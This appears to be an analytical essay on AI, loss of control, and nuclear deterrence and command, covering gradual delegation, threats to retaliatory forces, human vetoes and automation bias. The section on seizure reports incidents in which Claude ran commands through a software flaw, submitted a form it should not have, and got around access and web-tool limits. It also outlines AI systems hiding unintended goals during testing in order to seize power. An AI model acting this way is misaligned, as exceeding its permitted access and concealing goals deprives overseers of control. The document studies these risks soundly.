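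Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a government can lose control without any AI gaining it, and the AI involved can be far less capable than a superintelligence. Suppose two governments want to avoid a war, but their automated forces react to each other faster than either government can intervene. Both governments have lost control, although neither side's machines have goals of their own.

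Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. A government must be able to set and change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Its parts must work towards the same goals as the whole. Seizure happens when the AI systems inside a government stop working towards its goals. Delegation mainly damages the government's ability to decide and to change course.

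American military planning already puts AI in the middle of this loop. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, describe a Pentagon strategy for linking its forces in every domain. The strategy has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is central to interpreting incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also aims to include nuclear command and control. Commanders would still give the orders, but they would rely on a picture of events that AI had helped to assemble.

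### The argument for gradual delegation

The idea comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and Fujimoto and Benz now list it among the military risks that arms control should address. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, run offices and staff the security forces, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did this work, the state would depend less on its citizens and soldiers would be less able to restrain it by refusing orders, even if no AI plotted against anyone. They compare the result to states that live off oil revenue and have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

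The argument, as applied to war and peace, has five premises. The first is that AI advice is faster than human advice and often better. AI can analyse far more information than a team of officers can, and it doesn't get tired. But nobody can yet show that it gives better advice about nuclear war, because there are too few cases to learn from. If a system handled n similar, independent crises without a disaster, we could say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 3/n. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crises without a disaster. Ten such crises would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Human leaders have no better statistical record, so this objection supports caution about AI advice but doesn't show that human judgment is better.

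The next premise is that rivals will use AI too. Kulveit and colleagues expect fear of falling behind to push states to adopt AI early and aggressively. According to Fujimoto and Benz, defence contractors have already built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attack plans to soldiers. But states can buy such software without depending on it. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its spending on the command network and measure progress. An organization that still needs such a framework has probably not handed many important decisions to AI. However, its rivals see the contracts and announcements and might assume that it has.

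Another argument for this view is that a state that refuses to delegate decisions to AI will lose its advantage. Suppose that two states each get a payoff of 10 if both keep people in charge and 6 if both delegate. If only one delegates, it gets 12 and the other gets 3. Each state does better by delegating whatever its rival does, so both delegate and get 6 instead of 10. The best objection is that unreliable AI might not bring an advantage. If accidents cut the lone delegator's payoff from 12 to 9, a state does best to keep people in charge as long as its rival does the same. But if it expects its rival to delegate, it still does better by delegating, since it gets 6 rather than 3. Better evidence about AI's failures could therefore make restraint possible, but each state would also need some assurance that the other was holding back.

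Another part of the argument is that human skills and institutions will decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning to do a job because they expect AI to take it over, even if it can't do so yet. A defence ministry might hire fewer junior analysts and, 15 years later, have no senior ones able to challenge an AI system's assessment. Armed forces can prevent this if they are willing to pay for skills they rarely use. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. But learning to judge a foreign leader's intentions may take most of a career, far longer than the few weeks a midshipman needs to learn to use a sextant.

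Finally, politicians hold authority in name only. They still sign the orders, but AI systems tell them what is happening, draft their options and carry out their choices. Kulveit and colleagues think oversight boards might survive but be unable to control any of this, partly because they would need more AI to understand what they were overseeing.

Leaders have always depended on subordinates, however, and few presidents could interpret a radar track themselves. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. A president who leaves flight paths to a computer can still decide whether to go to war, as long as the whole system follows when the president changes the goal. Human staff help leaders keep this control because some of them question or refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will not do the same. Ten copies of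 one model might all give a president the same wrong assessment, with no warning that it was wrong. The premise that decisions will pass to AI systems depends heavily on how often officers overrule a machine's recommendations under pressure, which researchers can test.

### Whether people would resist

Even if each premise is plausible, people might notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in their account makes matters worse. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new military technology opens a door but that people decide whether to walk through it. Societies have reversed course before, and Jedlička expects the spread of AI to bring conflict and organized resistance.

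Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that resistance in one area weakens under pressure from others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend the proceeds on lobbying the state and influencing voters. This explains why resistance could fail, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. Jedlička himself counts lock-in, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse, among the forces at work, which supports the case for worrying about delegation.

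The public may find military delegation especially hard to resist because much of it is secret. People can see a driverless taxi or a closed office, but not the software that ranks threats in a command centre. Resistance would not necessarily make nuclear rivals safer, either. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social disruption before the technology arrives, and a government facing unrest at home might handle a crisis abroad badly.

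Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects on more empirical grounds. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he argued that people who expect AI to displace human control have overestimated how quickly this would happen. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people. His evidence comes mostly from the labour market, so it is weak evidence about military command.

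Ball (2026) published an essay version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*. The title refers to a belief he says is widespread in the AI industry, that AI will inevitably take over running society, whether or not that would be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives an example. Someone building AI at a large laboratory told her that he did not prefer permanent human disempowerment but could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. His remark is only anecdotal evidence, but the belief could do harm if it spread to governments. Jedlička recalls the classic case of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Officials who thought delegation was inevitable might likewise see no point in training people to do without AI.

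### Whether handing over some decisions would be right

Some people think it would be a mistake to keep humans in charge of everything. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is the self-driving car. If statistics show that it is safer than a human driver, people should drive much less. The argument could also apply to nuclear warning. If an AI were better than officers at recognizing false alarms, insisting on the officers' judgment could start a war that the AI would have avoided.

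This view became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic responded that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's top AI leader, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

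Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had told *The New York Times* that people should want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, though society would need time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. He told CBS the same month that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. This reasoning, like that of the state that prefers a payoff of 6 to one of 3, makes sense for each side separately but could leave both worse off.

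Amodei answered the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He said the report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favours automating many such tasks, but would slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors without adequate human supervision.

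Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. A follow-up article, Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quoted Amodei as saying that his rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All these executives sell competing systems, so their public statements are weak evidence of how much authority those systems will eventually get.

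Amodei's distinction works well for a car but less well for military command. Shooting down an incoming missile is a task, and deciding to go to war is an act of government. Much of what happens in a crisis lies in between. An AI could judge whether a radar signal was an attack, list the president's options and predict how the rival would respond to each. These are all tasks, but a president who merely picked from the list would have made only a small part of the decision. A government that accepted the distinction would still have to work out which combinations of tasks amounted to governing.

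Self-driving cars are also a poor guide to nuclear war. Cars make millions of journeys, their crashes are easy to count, and a company can recall a faulty model. The case for handing decisions to AI is strongest under those conditions, so it would apply better to checking sensors for faults, which engineers can test thousands of times, than to deciding whether to retaliate.

### Seizure and the evidence of unintended actions

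A seizure of power like the AGI Coup would take several failures at once. AI systems with unintended goals would probably have to hide those goals during testing, then gain access to something powerful and act before anyone could stop them. The usual objection is that a careful government could block the attempt at any stage, most simply by keeping AI away from weapons and communications.

Gradual delegation undermines that defence, because an AI that already ran an army's supply and communications would not have to break into them. Seizure and gradual disempowerment still require different precautions. Reliable methods for giving AI the intended goals would prevent most seizures, but Kulveit and colleagues stress that these would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment, because even perfectly obedient systems could make people unnecessary. Limits on what AI may control would help prevent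 both.

There is some evidence that current systems exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

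These cases involved websites and ordinary software, not military command, and none of the four kinds of behaviour amounts to an attempt to gain lasting power. Bypassing a restriction to finish a job is also different from pursuing a hidden goal. A list of cases can't show how often such behaviour occurs, or how a system would behave after officers had tested it for a particular military use and restricted its access. But the cases do show that a developer's instructions and technical limits don't always hold, even inside the company that built the model, which matters for any plan that relies on such limits to keep an AI adviser from acting on its own.

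*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Restricting a test in this way does little harm, but an armed force that had let its manual procedures lapse would find it much harder to disconnect a suspect system during a crisis.

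## Whether nuclear forces could still retaliate

A bid for dominance over a nuclear power fails if the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could remove that ability. It could find and destroy the victim's weapons, disrupt the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

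*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a strike that destroys a rival's ability to retaliate has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that a state with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors it would need. Most specialists in submarines and missile tracking are more doubtful.

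### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for a submarine's wake. Pimpale proposes adding satellite lasers, which can reach submarines up to 200 metres deep in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine after a satellite found it.

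Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) explains that a more sensitive search for submarines also produces more false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, which the searcher divides into 300,000 squares. A system that spots 99% of submarines but wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand will report about ten real contacts and 300 false ones. Better AI would reduce the false alarms, but the defender could cause more with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

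American missile submarines rely on tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay in "bastions" near home, where aircraft, mines and other submarines protect them. New sensors should help these defenders first, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast. American attack submarines are the main threat to the bastions, but their number fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects all three countries' missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

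Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is also confident that submarines will remain hard to find. Of the technologies in the study, only AI that processes passive sonar data improved detection, and it did so gradually. Warming may even make submarines harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it is shrinking the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

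Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, by contrast, warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding submarines may become an "insuperable" task by the 2050s, and an article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans could become transparent in the 2030s. The disagreement is partly because Sanchez assessed technologies already under discussion, while Bradbury and colleagues asked what future science might bring.

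AI could bring that future science sooner. Pruet and colleagues imagine that, from 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the technology would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), should serve until late this century. In the example, before the last submarine had gone on its first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of the submarines' service life.

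The tenfold speedup is only an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If AI sped up half the work tenfold but the other half, such as sea trials and manufacturing, took as long as before, progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)), and ten years would bring about 18 years' worth. Even a century of research also wouldn't make seawater transparent to radar. Still, the example is a reason for caution about estimates like Stefanick's. At ten times the usual pace, 20 years of sensor research would take two years. A navy could build more decoys in that time, but it couldn't redesign a submarine's hull.

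### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under camouflage and move often. Satellites can now be used to search for them much more frequently. Two early French satellites could photograph a target once a day, while 21 commercial SkySats can do so six times a day and in much finer detail (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). The SkySats' operator plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day.

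If satellites photograph an area six times a day at even intervals, a missile truck travelling at 50 km/h could get 200 km away between pictures. Thirty pictures a day would cut that distance to 40 km and make the area to search 25 times smaller. AI can narrow the search further by sorting images and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. A smaller search area matters because most public models of an attack on these trucks assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area with its limited number of nuclear warheads.

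Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, unlike ordinary cameras. Defenders of mobile missiles can respond with netting over roads, dummy trucks and short moves timed to avoid satellites. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, modelled several sensors working together and found that simple measures like these can easily protect the missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), thought that simple countermeasures could prevent continuous tracking of China's DF-31 missiles, but that their survival still wasn't guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

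AI also needs good examples to learn from. Pictures of China's clean missile launchers on parade in Beijing are of limited help in finding a dirty one under a bridge. Even after a launcher is correctly identified, Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the attacker must still send its location to a weapon, which has to arrive before the launcher moves. Mobile missiles nevertheless look more vulnerable than submarines, because many of the sensors that could find them are already in orbit.

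### Disrupting command and control

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. AI might help an attacker locate the mobile ones, but it would be of little use against bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit.

Software is the more plausible target. An article in Lawfare notes that American nuclear weapons cannot be hacked directly because they are not on a network, but that AI might find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could at least delay retaliation while other forces looked for submarines and trucks.

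An attacker couldn't safely test this plan. A test on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the network. Defenders have AI too. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is using it to help protect nuclear command from cyberattacks, although AI for nuclear operations is otherwise a low priority.

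Cutting a government off from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. Against a state with similar arrangements, a successful attack on communications could trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

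Outsiders know least about this route because governments keep the relevant software secret. AI's recent progress in finding software flaws is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that anyone could disable every channel at once.

### Shooting down the surviving missiles

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. AI might help distinguish warheads from decoys, though rivals would try to mislead it by altering their missile tests. Under a programme called Golden Dome, the United States is also planning orbital interceptors that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any decoys.

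*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so the government would have to replace the equivalent of the whole fleet every five years.

An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it has to fly, which is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor. Take a missile that burns for 180 seconds and an interceptor that travels at 4 km per second. If AI and better sensors cut the time for detection and release from 45 seconds to 15, the reach grows from 540 km to 660 km, and the defender needs about a third fewer interceptors. If the rival then builds a missile that burns for only 100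 seconds, which the physicist Richard Garwin thought feasible in 1990, the reach falls to 340 km and the defender needs almost four times as many interceptors as at 660 km. Both interceptor estimates ignore the size of the launch area.

Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release would leave almost no time for a decision and might lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch. A rival could also avoid the interceptors. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

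Pimpale thinks AI could make defence cheaper than attack. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two equally expensive. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult, because research and overheads make up only about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites. Eliminating them entirely would make the products two to three times cheaper, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale thinks these costs have room to fall, since an instrument that satellites use for orientation can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

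### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to destroy almost all of the other side's nuclear forces at nearly the same time. The table shows what happens to ten submarines under different assumptions. In the first three rows, each submarine's survival is independent of the others'.

| Assumption | All ten destroyed | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of destroying each | 35% | 65% |
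| 99% chance of destroying each | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9% chance of destroying each | 99% | 1% |
| 95% chance that tracking works (then 99% for each), 5% that it fails completely | 86% | 14% |

The strike must also destroy the victim's other weapons. If the victim has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. The chance of destroying all the launchers and all ten submarines is about 33%.

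The last row of the table shows the effect of correlated failure. One AI system might track every submarine, so a single software error or clever decoy could hide them all. Each submarine in that row has, on average, a 94% chance of being destroyed. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would destroy all ten 54% of the time. Correlation raises this to 86%, because successes also occur together, but it also creates a 5% chance that all ten survive, which would practically never happen with independent failures. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

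Some leaders might still strike despite the risk of retaliation. Under the formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a strike with a 35% chance of success is justified only if the gain from success would be nearly twice the damage from retaliation. At a 90% chance, the gain need only be about a tenth of that damage. Both figures assume that the attempt has no downside of its own. American planners have also long valued damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thought war was coming anyway might therefore order a strike that was likely to leave some weapons intact.

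But the 90% would be an estimate from a system that nobody had tried in a real attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, or believe it strongly enough to launch hundreds of warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Some historical evidence supports this. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike, and Washington never attempted one.

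### When the fear comes first

Pimpale expects that if governments come to believe AI could weaken their deterrents, even if it can't, they will build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack.

Building more weapons can preserve the ability to retaliate for a while. If each submarine has a 90% chance of being lost, having 20 instead of ten lowers the chance of losing all of them from 35% to 12%. But the rival may respond with more sensors and interceptors. If launch on warning carried a 1% chance each year of a launch on a false alarm, the chance of at least one such launch over 20 years would be about 18%, even if the rival never acquired the feared capability.

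A government that expects to lose contact with its forces may also let lower-ranking commanders launch without further orders. Winter-Levy warns that this makes an accident more likely, and that driving nuclear missiles around faster to avoid satellites does too. Horowitz thinks that states that doubt they could retaliate, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, will be the most tempted to automate nuclear decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about weaker states that are falling further behind.

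Reassuring these states would be hard, because the most important advance might be invisible. They could easily see thousands of interceptors in orbit, but not a better program for analysing existing satellite pictures. A government couldn't easily prove that it had no such program, so its rivals might assume that it did.

### Whether AI could make retaliation more secure

The same technologies can protect nuclear forces. AI could design better decoys and help submarines detect pursuers. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to replace the few big ones that now provide warning and communications, so an attacker would have to hit far more targets. Horowitz adds that recognizing a launch faster could give leaders more time to think.

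A mistake could do the most harm in early warning. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction. Developers would have to train an early-warning AI on simulations, and it might still misread an unusual real signal even if it handled every simulation perfectly.

AI is more likely to strengthen a state's ability to retaliate if the state has time to adapt. Many of the defences are cheap, and a state doesn't need the best AI to put nets over a road or build dummy trucks. But if AI produces new sensors faster than rivals can respond, their forces may at times be exposed. Existing evidence suggests that a reliable disarming strike against Russia or China is unlikely with technologies that analysts can now describe. That evidence is much less informative about a world in which AI has sped up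 military research tenfold.

Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to judge empirically how AI affects strategic stability. Sea trials could supply some of it. A navy could try to track several of its own submarines at once, for weeks, while their crews used decoys and jamming. The useful result would be how often the navy knew where all of them were at the same moment, since finding one submarine once is little evidence that a disarming strike would work. Armies could run similar trials with mobile launchers, and engineers could test AI attacks on copies of their own command networks.

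Governments would probably keep the results secret, but outsiders could watch the price of interceptors and underwater drones, and how long new sensors take to get from the laboratory to the sea. If those prices and delays fell tenfold, Pimpale's argument would become much stronger. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does, so it would be an even clearer sign if the United States decided to move warheads off its submarines.

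## Whether a human veto works under pressure

A state whose submarines would survive an attack doesn't have to retaliate within minutes, but its leaders could still start a war by acting on a false warning. Several governments have pledged to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president makes that decision, and can order a nuclear strike or refuse to order one without anyone else's consent.

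That is formal authority. It amounts to an effective veto only if four conditions hold:

1. The person has enough time to understand the proposed action, check the reasons for it and stop it.
2. The person has independent information, meaning some evidence that did not come through the system making the recommendation.
3. There are real alternatives, so that refusing doesn't look like accepting defeat.
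4. The person has the technical and institutional power to refuse. The order to stop must reach the weapons, and colleagues must obey it.

Losing any one of these can make the veto ineffective. For example, a president with an hour to decide is no safer than one with five minutes if every screen in the room shows the output of the same faulty program.

| Condition | President receiving a missile warning | Commander approving AI-proposed targets | Minister using AI advice in negotiations |
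|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | Seconds to days, depending on the length of the list | Usually days or weeks |
| Independent information | Separate satellites and radars, unless one program merges them | Fresh images, or analysts who know the site | Diplomats, allies and the other side itself |
| Alternatives | Waiting, if enough weapons would survive | Postponing the strike or choosing another target | Adjourning, or making a different offer |
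| Power to refuse | Almost complete in law | Limited by superiors who want results | Considerable, within the government's instructions |

The minister has the most time but may find it hardest to discover a mistake. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a rival will never accept inspections, so the minister doesn't propose them. If the prediction is wrong, nobody finds out, because the rival never has to answer. A false missile warning at least becomes obvious when no missiles land. Ministers could guard against such mistakes by having diplomats write their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and by occasionally testing a proposal that the AI predicts will fail.

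### Where AI enters nuclear command

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. AI can influence such a decision in several ways without authority to launch.

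AI can help decide which sensor readings count as a warning. American early-warning systems already automate part of this work, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. AI can also fuse intelligence by combining satellite, radar and other data into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would do this and find connections that analysts might miss.

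AI could then help to plan a response. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. AI could also choose routes for messages or block those that look like a cyberattack. Such a filter might stop a forged launch order, but it could also mistakenly block a genuine order to stand down.

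Suppose a system tells the president an attack is 95% certain and offers three retaliatory strikes of different sizes. The president picks the smallest and sees this as restraint, but the system did not offer the option of waiting ten minutes for the radars. For this reason, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that asking whether there is a "human in the loop" is not enough. It points out that nobody has settled what meaningful control would be when leaders depend on AI to understand events.

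### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the system's sensors.

Petrov had only minutes, but he had some independent evidence. Ground radars showed no missiles, although real ones would at first have been too far away to detect. He also knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and he thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about 50–50.

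Petrov had no formal veto. Only the Soviet leadership could order a launch, and his influence came from what he told its advisers. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to trust their own judgment. Soviet leaders might not have launched on the satellite report alone, so he may not have been the last barrier to war.

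An AI system could have made the night of Petrov's false alarm safer or more dangerous. Agahi notes that AI could look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault, and technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But a system that merged all the evidence into one score could have hidden the disagreement between the satellites and the radars, which was the most useful fact. Petrov's argument about the five missiles also depended on understanding strategy, and Agahi thinks AI may lack that kind of context. A current language model could easily make the same argument. However, the Petrov story is famous and probably in its training data, so this would be weak evidence that the model could recognize an unfamiliar kind of false alarm.

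### Experiments on automation bias

People can trust machines too little as well as too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting good automated advice in this way. The opposite happened in 2003. Patriot missile units routinely left the automated settings on, and faulty identification by the systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

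Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both aversion to AI advice and over-reliance on it. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make an officer worse at using it than no introduction.

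Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers also described each adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

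All the results in the table except the practice scores come from the AI-advised trials in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
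| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets also took the adviser's record into account, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The public changed their answers about equally often whatever the adviser's record. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the difference between the two groups, though they cannot prove it.

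Other explanations are possible. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained large after adjusting for practice scores (the table's third row). But the two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The training also doesn't seem to have made cadets more willing to accept correct advice. That measure counts everyone who kept a wrong answer, so it can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

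The conditions in the experiment were also much easier than those in a nuclear crisis. Participants formed their own view before hearing the AI's, and nobody died if they were wrong. They could also see the aircraft, whereas a president could not identify a missile by sight. The design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no alert. The experiment is good evidence that automation bias varies between groups, but only slight evidence about how often senior leaders would show it.

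It does suggest some ways to reduce the bias. Officers should know how well a system has performed in tests, and they should record their own judgment before they see its output. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

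The same research found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI cuts false missile warnings from ten a year to one. If officers used to believe 1% of false warnings and now believe 5% because they see them so rarely, the number they believe still falls by half, from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. But if they come to believe more than 10%, they will act on faulty information more often than before, and the better system will be more dangerous than the old one. Airport security firms deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert. Armed forces could put known mistakes into target lists during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

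### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they did so with help from the Maven Smart System, American military software made by Palantir. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one screen (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It can also suggest which unit should strike a target and with which weapons, then produce a new list of targets after reviewing the damage.

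One reviewer working for 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten teams sharing the list would have about 14 minutes per target. These figures are only illustrative. Planners had far longer to check the many targets they chose before the war, and many officers could have worked at once. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence.

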